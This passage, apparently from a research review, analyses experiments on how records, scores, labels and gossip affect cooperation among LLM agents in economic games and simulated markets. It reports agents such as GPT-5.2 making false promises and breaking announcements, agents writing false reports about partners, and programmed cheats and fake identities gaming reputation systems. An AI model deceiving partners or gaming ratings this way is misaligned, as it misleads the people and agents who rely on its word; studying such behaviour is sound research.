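In the baseline, agents played a single game and knew nothing about their partner. In the arrangement with records, they changed partners each round and saw either the partner's last three rounds or a fuller record that included earlier partners. In another arrangement, they kept the same partner throughout. Agents could also be offered a mediator, a program that follows a published plan and moves for any player who lets it. In the final arrangement, they could use a contract, which sets binding payments between the players for each move.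 The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The rows for single games show the published payoffs converted to the scale that Tewolde and colleagues use for their average.

| | Single game | Partner's record | Fuller record | Fixed partner | Mediator | Contract |
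|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 41 | 36 | 77 | 83 | 84 |
| Public goods | 3 | 17 | 10 | 33 | 47 | 88 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 36 | 67 | 71 |
| Trust game | 9 | 67 | 43 | 89 | 81 | 78 |
| Average | 7 | 32 | 23 | 59 | 70 | 80 |

Records helped most in the trust game and not at all in the traveller's dilemma, so the average of 32 depends heavily on which games were chosen. Contracts had the highest average, but a fixed partner worked better in the trust game.

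The trust-game figures show how often first movers trusted their partners, but not how often second movers shared. The pair's total is 20 if the first mover hands over the points and 8 if not, whatever the second mover does. A result of 67 therefore means that first movers handed over the points about two-thirds of the time, compared with 9 per cent in the single game.

Frequent defection in the first round may explain why records did not raise cooperation in the traveller's dilemma. Apart from the two Gemini agents, the models defected 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the first round of that game and of the public goods game, but were only slightly hesitant to cooperate in the trust game. Across the games, agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. If most agents start by defecting, most have a bad record by the second round,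 which gives their partners a reason to keep defecting.

The records may not have caused all of the rise from 9 to 67. Agents in the baseline played once, while those with records played many rounds and knew that later partners would see their moves. The students at Penn State met a series of strangers without records, but Tewolde and colleagues had no such condition for their agents. Their agents could also meet the same partner again, so some of the effect may be direct reciprocity. In a sample prompt, an agent is about to play Agent #10, which it also played in the previous round.

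Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models and conditions only three times. They caution that results from a single combination may not be statistically significant, so they rely on the averages.

The study also simulated a market in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. With a fixed partner, the average rose from 59 to 99, because models that sustained cooperation earned more and displaced the others. There is no equivalent figure for games in which agents see a partner's record, because the simulation needs a separate result for each pairing of models, and games with changing partners don't provide one.

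### Agents compared with people

In every game except the traveller's dilemma, agents cooperated least when they played only once, more when shown a partner's record, and most with a fixed partner. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels found the same order among people. Tewolde and colleagues instead contrast their result with an experiment by Dufwenberg and co-authors, in which people tended to give more under indirect than direct reciprocity. But that experiment tested whether people who receive help pass it on to someone else (as Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote), not the effect of showing a partner's record.

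The effects also look similar in size at first. Among people at Penn State, seeing a partner's record raised completed trades by 45 per cent as much as keeping the same partner did. The equivalent figure, based on the agents' average, is 48 per cent.

This resemblance means little, because the average for agents depends on which games are included. The figure is 46 per cent in both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 72 per cent in the trust game and slightly below zero in the traveller's dilemma, so a different selection could have produced almost any average in that range. The measures also differ, because a completed trade at Penn State needed an honest seller as well as a trusting buyer, while the trust-game score depends only on the first mover.

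A closer comparison is between first movers and the Penn State buyers:

| | No record | Record | Fixed partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers at Penn State who ordered | 37% | 56% | 83% |
| AI first movers who trusted | 9% | 67% | 89% |

Records raised trust by 58 percentage points among agents and 19 among people. The agents had more room to improve, partly because people were already fairly trusting without records. The games also had different payoffs, and the people were students who knew when their game would end, which reduced trade in the final rounds. The results support the view that records can raise trust between agents, but these differences make it unclear whether records work better for agents than for people.

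### What agents did with the records

Agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. However, partners had no history only in the first round, before anyone could have lost points to a defector. Buyers in the Penn State study also ordered more often from sellers they hadn't tried than from sellers who had just shipped, probably for much the same reason. A fair test would compare both kinds of partner in the same round.

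Agents seem to differ from people in how they use extra information. In the helping game, people gave most when they saw both their partner's last act and its circumstances. But the fuller record made agents less cooperative in all four games, although the difference was small except in the trust game.

In theory, the extra detail should help, but it is hard to read because the prompt presents it as a branching tree of moves and points. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that how they worded this information may be part of the problem.

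Shorter histories also seemed to work better. Tewolde and colleagues varied the number of rounds on display in the prisoner's dilemma, with these rates of cooperation:

| Rounds shown | Partner's record | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 41% | 36% |
| 4 | 42% | 41% |

The evidence that showing less of a partner's record helps is weak. Cooperation fell when the window grew from two rounds to three, but not from three to four, and with a two-round window the fuller record did at least as well as the simple one. A short window may help because an early defection drops out of it sooner, or because models handle long logs badly, as Tewolde and colleagues suggest.

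Longer histories raised trust among people in the experiments by Keser and by Duffy and colleagues. Those participants saw a count of past ratings or how often a partner had honoured trust, while the agents tested by Tewolde and colleagues had to work through every round of a partner's history. Agents might also do better with a count, but Tewolde and colleagues didn't test one.

When agents were shown the simple record, cooperation fell from 54 to 41 and then 32 per cent as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 80 and then 90 per cent, whereas theory predicts a rise. With a fixed partner, neither the chance of another round nor the length of the history made much difference to cooperation.

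Records may have protected GPT-4o, the most cooperative agent. In the single prisoner's dilemma, it earned an average of 0.72 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. With records, it earned 1.58, more than any other agent. Other agents may have cooperated with GPT-4o because of its good record, but it could also have earned some of those points by defecting against cooperators.

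People who have just lost money to one seller become less willing to buy from others. It is unclear whether AI agents do the same. Tewolde and colleagues grouped decisions by what the current partner had done in the previous round, but not by what had happened to the deciding agent. In a footnote, they speculate that a few uncooperative agents could "poison the well" for everyone. This could easily happen, because each agent's prompt included its own recent losses as well as its partner's record.

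### A score from −5 to +5

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave agents a numerical score. They used five small models that anyone can download, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Three were reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. The other two were instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests.

Each trial was a single prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. The score rose by one point for each recent act of cooperation and fell by one for each defection. In half the trials, the agent read in its prompt that its own choice would change its public score and be visible to future opponents. In the other half, it read that the choice was anonymous.

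| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high-scored partners, compared with low-scored ones | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the choice was public | 12 points | 4 points |

The figures are differences in percentage points. High scores were +3 to +5 and low scores −5 to −3. The agents always saw the score together with the list of moves behind it, so they may have been responding to the list. The result therefore doesn't show that a score alone affects cooperation between agents, which the experiment by Ignat and colleagues did show for people.

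In this game, a selfish agent should ignore the score. Two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. When one agent defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator 0. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting always earns p + 1 more. One of the reasoning models wrote out this calculation in a longer version of the game.

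A higher score makes defection more tempting, because it suggests p is higher. This may explain why, in private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect +5 than against those with +4. In the trust game, by contrast, a good score gives even a selfish first mover a reason to trust.

Being observed probably had a small effect because the agents had little to gain from a good record. The prompt mentioned future opponents, but the game ended after one move and the agent never met any. The effect might be larger in a market where good records bring in more business.

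### Why a response to scores can lower total cooperation

An agent can respond strongly to scores without cooperating more overall. Suppose it cooperates with high-scored partners 80 per cent of the time and with low-scored partners 27 per cent, the gap Jung and colleagues found for reasoning models. If half its partners have high scores and half have low ones, it cooperates about 54 per cent of the time. That is an increase if it would have cooperated 40 per cent of the time without scores, but a decrease if it would have cooperated 60 per cent.

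Jung and colleagues can't show which of these happened. Only ten of their 1,010 trials had no score, far too few for a reliable baseline. The partners were only descriptions in a prompt, so they couldn't change their behavior to earn a better score.

A later experiment with larger models gives a better idea of the baseline. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Before the first round, the prompt either described the partner as cooperative or competitive, supposedly based on a questionnaire, or gave no information about it. The partner was actually one of two scripts, and its behaviour did not depend on the label. One script rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection, while the other cooperated just enough to exploit the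 model.

The models cooperated 61.9 per cent of the time with partners labelled cooperative and 41.5 per cent with those labelled competitive. The published averages imply about 60 per cent for partners with no label. The cooperative label therefore raised cooperation by about 2 percentage points, while the competitive label lowered it by about 18.

If half the partners have good labels and half have bad ones, cooperation averages about 52 per cent, 8 percentage points lower than with no labels. In this experiment, labels would raise total cooperation only if more than about 90 per cent of partners had good ones. Labels may not lower cooperation in a real market, where the prospect of a bad label could make agents behave better. But if they don't improve anyone's behaviour, labels like these mostly reduce cooperation with partners who have bad ones.

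If labels are accurate, withholding cooperation from badly labelled partners can still protect an agent from cheats. Here the labels were uninformative, so the models withheld cooperation from generous partners as well as exploitative ones. Claude tended to defect at first against a generous partner with a bad label, then quickly switched to cooperating.

### Experience usually outweighs the label

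The partner's actual behaviour had a much larger effect than the label. The models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with exploitative ones. The models could learn from up to 19 rounds, so the label would probably matter more in a market where most deals are one-off.

The last round shows how much models differ. The table shows how often each player cooperated with a generous partner in that round, combined across the partner's facial expressions. The figures for people come from an earlier study on which de Melo and colleagues based their design.

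| Partner's label | People | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 57% | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| No label | 53% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| Competitive | 47% | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, whatever the label. Only Gemini still responded to the label, and it did so more strongly than people did. Each of Gemini's figures comes from only 30 games, but the pattern is clear. A label that changes one model's behaviour may have no effect on another's, so a marketplace that tests its scores on a single model could be badly misled.

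Smaller open models differed even more. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 rarely cooperated with a partner with a bad label, even if it behaved generously. Llama 4 and one of the Kimi models sometimes cooperated less when the partner had a good label than when it had none. De Melo and colleagues ran only five games per condition with these models, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

Agents can also show trust by checking a partner's work less often. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) gave six models a memory of earlier games with the same partner. When the partner was always reliable, the four most capable models reduced their checking by about 60 to 85 per cent. When the partner failed once early on, checking stayed high, although it eased somewhat in later games. GPT-5.4 mini normally made 1.94 checks per game, compared with 1.15 with a reliable partner and 2.32 with one that had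 failed once at the start.

This is further evidence that agents respond to their own experience of a partner. The same behaviour would be harmful if the partner's operator changed the model behind the name, because agents that had learned to trust the old model would barely check the new one.

### The same record from a different partner

Agents can respond differently to the same record depending on who they think produced it. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this with a version of the 1995 trust game in which a model moved first. The partner was a person, a user of AI assistants, or an AI agent. The model saw either no record or the partner's last three or ten exchanges with others.

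Kumar and colleagues first further trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented documents. Some copies read that people mostly use AI assistants to help others, and some read that people mostly use them to exploit others. The table shows how much the copies sent after seeing a record of ten exchanges. In some trials, the copies saw the same record, but a random device decided how much to return instead of the partner.

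| Record and partner | Trained on helpful users | Trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Generous record, person | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Generous record, AI-assistant user | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Generous record, random device | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Exploitative record, person | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Exploitative record, random device | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The copies trained on exploitative users sent AI-assistant users only half as much as they sent other people with the same generous record. They sent almost nothing to a person with an exploitative record, but more than $7 to a device with the same record. This difference makes little financial sense, because both records showed the same low returns. The copies seem to have reacted more to a person's supposed motives than to how much money they could expect back.

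The two kinds of copy still differed substantially when a mark showed that the platform had verified a person's record. This suggests that doubt about whether the record was genuine does not fully explain the problem. Some models can therefore distrust a whole class of partners even when a marketplace displays accurate records.

These copies had unusual training, so the amounts they sent don't show how ordinary models behave. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another open model, OLMo, the copies trained on exploitative users again sent more to a device than to a person with the same bad record. But unlike the Qwen copies, they didn't send the device more than the other copies did. Training may also affect trust between agents less than trust in people, because when no record was shown, the two kinds of Qwen copy differed less in what they sent to AI agents than to people.

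Longer records had an unexpected effect here too. After three exploitative exchanges, both kinds of copy sent a person nothing. After ten, the copies trained on helpful users sent $4.30, even though the extra exchanges were further evidence that the partner would keep the money.

Asking a model how much it trusts a partner can't replace these tests of behaviour. In the last round of the game run by de Melo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 often expected a generous partner to cooperate but defected anyway. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) compared the trust that three older models expressed in a questionnaire with how much they invested in a partner and how easily that partner persuaded them. The questionnaire answers had either little correlation with this behaviour or a strongly negative one.

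### Agents told to maximise their own points

Tewolde and colleagues wanted to find arrangements that don't depend on kind users or developers, so they told every agent to maximise its own points. This makes the single game a hard test of cooperation. Except for GPT-4o, the models usually defected, and almost none of the written reasoning mentioned trust or the common good.

The selfish instruction leaves a lot of room for records to raise cooperation. A display can add less when agents would cooperate with strangers anyway, as with the people who gave 75 per cent of the time when giving cost little. The large increase in the trust game may therefore apply only to agents with similarly selfish instructions.

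These agents also seem to have cooperated for different reasons from people. GPT-5.2 classified the reasoning that the agents wrote before each move. Across the arrangements, the most common reasons for cooperating were self-interest and the search for a stable strategy. Agents sometimes mentioned returning a favour or punishing a betrayal when they had a fixed partner, but not when they were shown records. Written reasoning may not reveal what determines a model's choice, but if it does, these agents cooperated with strangers mainly to protect their own future earnings.

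People in Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment still showed some indirect reciprocity when nobody would see their decisions, but agents instructed to be selfish might not. Such agents may also stop cooperating when they know that a contract is about to end. GPT-5.2 stopped cooperating in the last round of the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, even though it had no instruction to be selfish beyond the rules given to human participants.

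Claude's behaviour may depend more on its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated with every generous partner in that last round, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually defected in the single games run by Tewolde and colleagues. The instruction to maximise points could explain the difference, but so could the newer version or the 19 rounds of generosity that came first. De Melo and colleagues also told the models that their partner was a participant from an online pool, so the models may have thought they were playing with a person.

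Within a single experiment, Jung and colleagues changed the wording of the prompt but kept the rules and payoffs the same. They added a reminder that the best move in one round may not lead to the highest total over the whole game. In repeated games with a fixed partner, the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous and exploitative partners rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. The reminder had almost no effect on Llama 3.1, which cooperated slightly more with exploitative partners than with generous ones, with or without the reminder.

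The reminder seems to have made Qwen consider how its current move would affect later rounds. It didn't give Qwen a kinder goal, since Qwen was already trying to maximise its score. A marketplace that displays scores could add a similar line saying that future partners will see what an agent does now. Jung and colleagues didn't test the reminder with displayed scores, and the result for Llama suggests it would help only some models.

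## AI agents that score or gossip about each other

In the experiments so far, software or experimenters supplied the records and labels that agents read. When agents write the judgements themselves, the result also depends on what they pay attention to, and they may not pay attention to whether a partner cooperates.

### A private score from 1 to 5

The private scores in the experiment by Shi and colleagues are judgements of this kind. The agents used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and played six games in groups of five. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then made its actual move, which didn't have to match. Judging by the published prompts, an agent carried only the scores and the short comments with them from one round to the next.

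No group played without scores, so the experiment can't show whether scoring raised cooperation. Agents also couldn't leave their group, so they couldn't use the scores to find better partners. But the results do give a good idea of what the agents were scoring.

The instructions were ambiguous about how to score an agent that announces it will defect and then does. Such an agent fits the descriptions of both a 1, which meant that a partner would "definitely defect/lie", and a 5, which meant that it "reliably follows through".

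### Scores that track honesty

One of the games was the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets $5 more enjoyment but pays only $1.20 more, because the $6 difference is split five ways. If everyone switches, each diner comes out $2 ahead, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish.

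| Five agents using the same model | Announcements broken | Average score given | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 1.17 | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27% | 2.58 | $2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 1.07 | $2.99 |

The GPT agents usually promised to order the cheap dish and always ordered the expensive one, while the Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. The Llama group was the only one to cooperate, did so almost perfectly, and earned 50% more than the other groups. Yet its agents gave one another the lowest average score of any single-model group, so anyone choosing partners by these scores would have avoided them.

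Scores could also rise without any cooperation. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT, every agent ordered the expensive dish and earned about $2 a round. At first, about nine in ten announcements were false promises to order the cheap dish. Shi and colleagues report that by the fourth round the agents were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish, and that scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0.

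Their detailed results suggest that this happened mainly when a single GPT joined four Claudes. When the GPT announced first, the average score the Claudes gave it rose from 2.76 in the first five rounds to 4.06 in the last five. When a single Claude announced first among four GPTs, the GPTs broke 66 per cent of their announcements, and the average score Claude gave them rose only from 1.28 to 2.17. Payoffs were the same in both groups, so the difference in scores probably reflects honesty.

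The same pattern appears across the other games. In the published averages for the 18 single-model combinations of model and game, the correlation between broken announcements and scores is about −0.87. Scores didn't depend on honesty alone. By the fifth round of the public goods game, the GPT agents were breaking only 11 per cent of their announcements, but they contributed almost nothing to the shared pot and gave one another an average score of 2.08. In the same game, Claude agents became more honest and more generous, and their average score reached 4.19.

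A score like this would be hard to use in a marketplace because a buyer couldn't tell whether a low number meant broken promises or bad deals. It would help to ask agents separately whether the partner did what it said and whether it cooperated.

### Honest in one game, unreliable in another

Even a score that measures only honesty may not apply to a different task. The table shows how often agents didn't do what they had announced when all five used the same model.

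| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar (going out pays only if fewer than half go) | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing from a shared lake | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (everyone loses if nobody volunteers) | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | 15% | 0% | 25% |

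Claude never broke an announcement in the weakest-link game but broke 62 per cent of them in the volunteer's dilemma. Llama broke between 10 and 99 per cent of its announcements, depending on the game. It was the most reliable model in the fishing game but by far the least reliable in the public goods game, so a partner there who relied on its good score from the fishing game would be badly misled.

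An average over all six games would still be somewhat informative, since Claude broke about 33 per cent of its announcements, GPT 48 per cent and Llama 64 per cent. But a buyer who relied on that average would choose Claude over Llama for the fishing game, where Claude broke its announcements five times as often as Llama did.

These rates count every mismatch between words and actions, including harmless ones. An agent that says it will catch three fish and takes two has broken its word, but it has left more for everyone else. The Llama agents in the El Farol game were also unreliable without exploiting anyone. Their earnings were almost exactly zero, which means they said they would go to the bar and then nearly always stayed home.

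Conduct also changed within a single game. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round but only 6 per cent in the second. In the volunteer's dilemma, the share of announcements that GPT agents broke rose from 10 per cent to about a third. A score based on one early encounter would have been much too low for the Claude agents and too high for the GPT agents.

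The games reward honesty differently, which probably explains some of this variation. In the weakest-link game, players want to match one another's effort, so a truthful announcement helps the speaker. In the diner's dilemma, a diner gains by making a false promise that persuades others to order the cheap dish. A marketplace should therefore show which task a score comes from, and treat scores from tasks with different incentives as weak evidence.

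Partners also can't see an agent's private plan, which may be more informative than its record. Where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90 per cent of the breaches already appeared in their plans. An operator who read those plans could catch many false promises before the agent acted. This wouldn't always work, because in the volunteer's dilemma only 4.5 per cent of GPT's breaches matched its earlier plan.

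### When the score doesn't protect the agent giving it

A lone Llama agent did badly in the diner's dilemma. When it announced first, it averaged $0.82 a round while the four GPT agents playing with it averaged $2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged $0.02 and they averaged $2.62. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Shi and colleagues think Llama treats announcements as commitments and orders the cheap dish when others promise to, while GPT and Claude treat them as not binding.

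This explanation is plausible for the GPT groups, where the GPTs broke 79 per cent of their announcements. It fits the Claude groups less well. The payoffs imply that the Claudes ordered the expensive dish almost every time, and they broke only 14 per cent of their announcements, so they usually said in advance what they would do. Llama still ordered the cheap dish about half the time, compared with about 31 per cent among the GPTs, and it seems to have lost more money to the Claudes than to the GPTs.

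Scoring the other agents did little to protect Llama. Its average score for the Claudes rose from 2.08 in the first half of the game to 3.27 in the second, even though they kept earning more at its expense. It gave the GPTs only 1.21 and then 1.77, but it couldn't leave the group. It could have avoided the loss by always ordering the expensive dish, yet it didn't do so consistently, despite the low scores it gave the GPTs.

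One result doesn't fit this pattern. When two Llamas joined three GPTs, the Llamas averaged $4.38 and the GPTs $1.53. Those payoffs imply that the GPTs ordered the cheap dish about 90 per cent of the time, although in groups of five GPTs none ever ordered it. Either GPT behaves very differently in that mixture or the published table has the two models' results swapped.

### Gossip among agents who can drop a partner

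Scores are more useful when agents can share them and act on them. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built RepuNet, a system that lets agents do both. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner in words and scores it from −1 to 1. The agent then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact and whether to tell another agent about the encounter.

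An agent that hears gossip rates its credibility on a five-point scale, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip was hard to believe. It can then revise its opinion of the agent the gossip is about and drop that agent as a contact. Two agents can hold quite different opinions of the same partner because there is no central score.

In the main experiment, Ren and colleagues ran 20 agents on GPT-4o mini, telling half to be self-interested and half to care about others. The agents faced a prisoner's dilemma, a decision whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which a trustee could break an agreement about how to divide the proceeds. The table shows cooperation in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

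| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judgements or gossip | 9% | 19% | 17% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Judgements only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Judgements and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |

The judgements raised cooperation greatly. Adding gossip raised it by only another 2 to 4 percentage points, which could be chance. Agents in a group of 20 can learn a lot about one another first-hand, so most of the gain probably came from direct experience. Gossip might matter more in a large market where few agents have met. The results for gossip alone varied widely between runs, especially in the investment game. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20 per cent without judgements, but their figures show this only for groups that also had no gossip.

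The experiment doesn't separate the effect of avoiding bad partners from the effect of better conduct. Agents were clearly choosing partners, since those with good reputations formed clusters and cut off those with bad ones. But the energy-saving game suggests that conduct improved too, because each agent decided for itself whether to take part. If all 20 agents count equally, a participation rate of 85 per cent means that at least 70 per cent of the self-interested agents joined. Without the reputation system, participation was so low that most of the agents told to care about others must have stayed out.

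It is less clear why conduct improved. In RepuNet, each agent also writes and updates a judgement of itself, including how others are likely to see it. This could make an agent more cooperative even if other agents' opinions had no consequences. Ren and colleagues removed the judgements of self and others together, so they can't tell which mattered.

The effect also appeared in models other than GPT-4o mini. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose from 10 to 95 per cent with Qwen3 Plus and from 25 to 95 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Again, half the agents had instructions to be cooperative, which makes this an easier test than a market full of profit-seeking agents.

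The agents also seldom spoke ill of one another in the energy-saving game, where software that classifies the tone of text rated about 90 per cent of their gossip as positive. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip, though it looks much like eBay ratings, which are also mostly positive. Agents that others mentioned frequently tended to have good reputations, so in such a system a lack of gossip about an agent may be a warning sign.

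### Public messages among selfish strangers

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, instructing every agent to maximise its own earnings. Nine agents played the helping game, where giving cost the donor 1 and brought the recipient 5. No pair met twice, so an agent could never repay a donor directly. Each agent alternated between donor and recipient and made only about four decisions to give or keep.

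After each decision, the recipient chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a message about the donor that all the agents could read. The message didn't have to be true. By contrast, according to Zhu and colleagues, the agents in an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), had central access to information about other agents' interactions and played a game with a known end.

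In theory, messages can sustain giving if the game has no known end. A donor pays 1 now and stands to receive 5 in the next round if it keeps its good reputation, so giving is worthwhile if the donor values the next round at least one-fifth as much as the present one. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can be an equilibrium with honest messages, though in their proof the recipient is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Universal selfishness is also an equilibrium.

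The table shows how often agents gave when all the agents in a group ran on the same model. The last column covers games in which the agents knew which round would be final.

| Model | No messages, no known end | Messages, no known end | Messages, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
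| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

This gain must have come from agents behaving better, because they could not choose their partners, and in six of the eight groups there were no generous partners to find, since nobody gave anything without messages. The figures for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are imprecise because they varied a lot between the five runs, but every model gave more when recipients could write about donors.

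Most models seem to have given for selfish reasons. Six of the eight almost entirely stopped giving when they knew which round was last, as the theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues also told agents to value each future round only one-tenth as much as the one before, too little to make giving worthwhile. DeepSeek with reasoning then never gave, o4-mini gave 1 per cent of the time, and Kimi gave about half the time. GPT-4o mini still gave every time, which suggests that it was either generous or bad at the calculation.

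Some of the increase may be due to the instructions rather than the messages. Donors in the message groups read that a permanent public message could affect how others treated them later, while donors in the other groups read that nobody else would observe them. The main prompts also explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium, though Zhu and colleagues found that this helped only some weaker models and wasn't the main cause of cooperation. Such prompts may help explain why these agents did so well compared with Tewolde and colleagues' agents, which often began by defecting.

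The results also depended on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma with messages and no known end, DeepSeek with reasoning again cooperated every time, but Llama, which gave 94 per cent of the time in the helping game, cooperated only 17 per cent of the time. Gemini cooperated 23 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini cooperated 95 per cent of the time, but it had already cooperated 91 per cent of the time without messages.

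### False reports and one-digit ratings

Some messages were plainly false. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused to give, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor for defecting after the donor gave to it. These two models also gave least often in the helping game with messages and no known end. False reports might be part of the reason, since they make giving less likely to earn a good reputation, but weaker models may just be worse at both reporting accurately and playing the game.

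Zhu and colleagues added agents programmed to cheat to test whether the others could protect themselves. When one agent always refused to give and never wrote messages, the others helped it less and less as evidence against it built up. They avoided the cheat but did not improve its conduct, because its program never changed. In a second test, two cheats praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the cheats, apparently because they compared the messages with their own experience.

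That result is encouraging, but two liars in a small group of agents make for a mild attack. An operator with hundreds of fake (Sybil) identities could flood the log with praise, and a newcomer would have no experience of its own to check that praise against.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which digit was good. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. Zhu and colleagues think that words help because they convey a norm as well as a fact. A written message can include the reason a donor refused to help, for example that the recipient was a known cheat.

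People in the experiment by Ignat and colleagues cooperated as much when shown a partner's numerical score as when shown the partner's identity, so agents may need more explanation than people do. But the agents' score was very crude, a single binary digit, while the human score summarised a whole history. The agent experiment did not test a score with a wider range or one with a comment beside it, which is closer to what marketplaces use.

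### Trust games and product reviews

Messages were less reliable in a repeated version of the 1995 trust game, in which each player wrote a public message about the other after each round.

| Model | Share sent, no messages | Share sent, messages | Share returned, no messages | Share returned, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 47% | 67% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning off | 20% | 42% | 13% | 45% |
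| Llama 4 Maverick | 19% | 24% | 27% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 70% | 0% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 32% | 0% | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1% | 15% | 0% | 6% |

The results for Kimi and Gemini show that a reputation system can't get started if nobody sends money, because second movers then have nothing to return and can't earn a good review. Even where trust increased, first movers sometimes lost money on average. They need a third of the tripled money back to break even, and the average returns for Llama, o4-mini and Qwen were below that.

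Zhu and colleagues also tested reviews in a small market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers chose between high quality and low quality, which was cheaper, while buyers could order a standard product, pay more for a customised one, or refuse to buy. According to the prompts, the software matched each buyer with a seller, so buyers couldn't switch to a rival with better reviews. Any increase in quality therefore came from sellers changing their behaviour.

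With DeepSeek in reasoning mode, the share of high-quality products rose from 11 to 99 per cent once buyers could post reviews, and purchases of customised products rose from 8 to 95 per cent. GPT-4o mini, which was generous in the other games, supplied high-quality products only 13 per cent of the time, and average earnings in its market hardly changed.

Buyers earned more with reviews in all eight markets, but sellers earned more in only four. Keser found a similar imbalance among people. The Kimi market shows how this can happen. High-quality production rose from 26 to 99 per cent with reviews, but buyers chose the customised product only 38 per cent of the time, so sellers paid for better quality without getting enough of the more profitable orders. Their average earnings fell from 1.05 to 0.76 a round, while buyers' earnings doubled.

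## Simulated markets with AI buyers and sellers

A review is only useful if the buyer can tell whether the purchase was any good, and for many services the buyer never fully finds out. A driver whose car runs again after a repair doesn't know whether the mechanic replaced a part that was fine, or charged for one that was never installed. Economists call services like this credence goods. Erlei and Meub (2026) had AI agents trade a credence good in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, under almost the same rules that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) used with students in *The Economics of Credence Goods*.

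### A repair the buyer can't judge

Each market has four sellers and four buyers. In every round, each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Sellers post a price for each treatment, and buyers choose a seller or stay out. The seller then learns how big the problem is, picks a treatment and decides which of the two prices to charge. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out gets 1.6.

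A seller can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), giving the expensive one for a small problem (over-treatment), or charging the high price for the cheap treatment (overcharging). Buyers can detect under-treatment because the problem remains.

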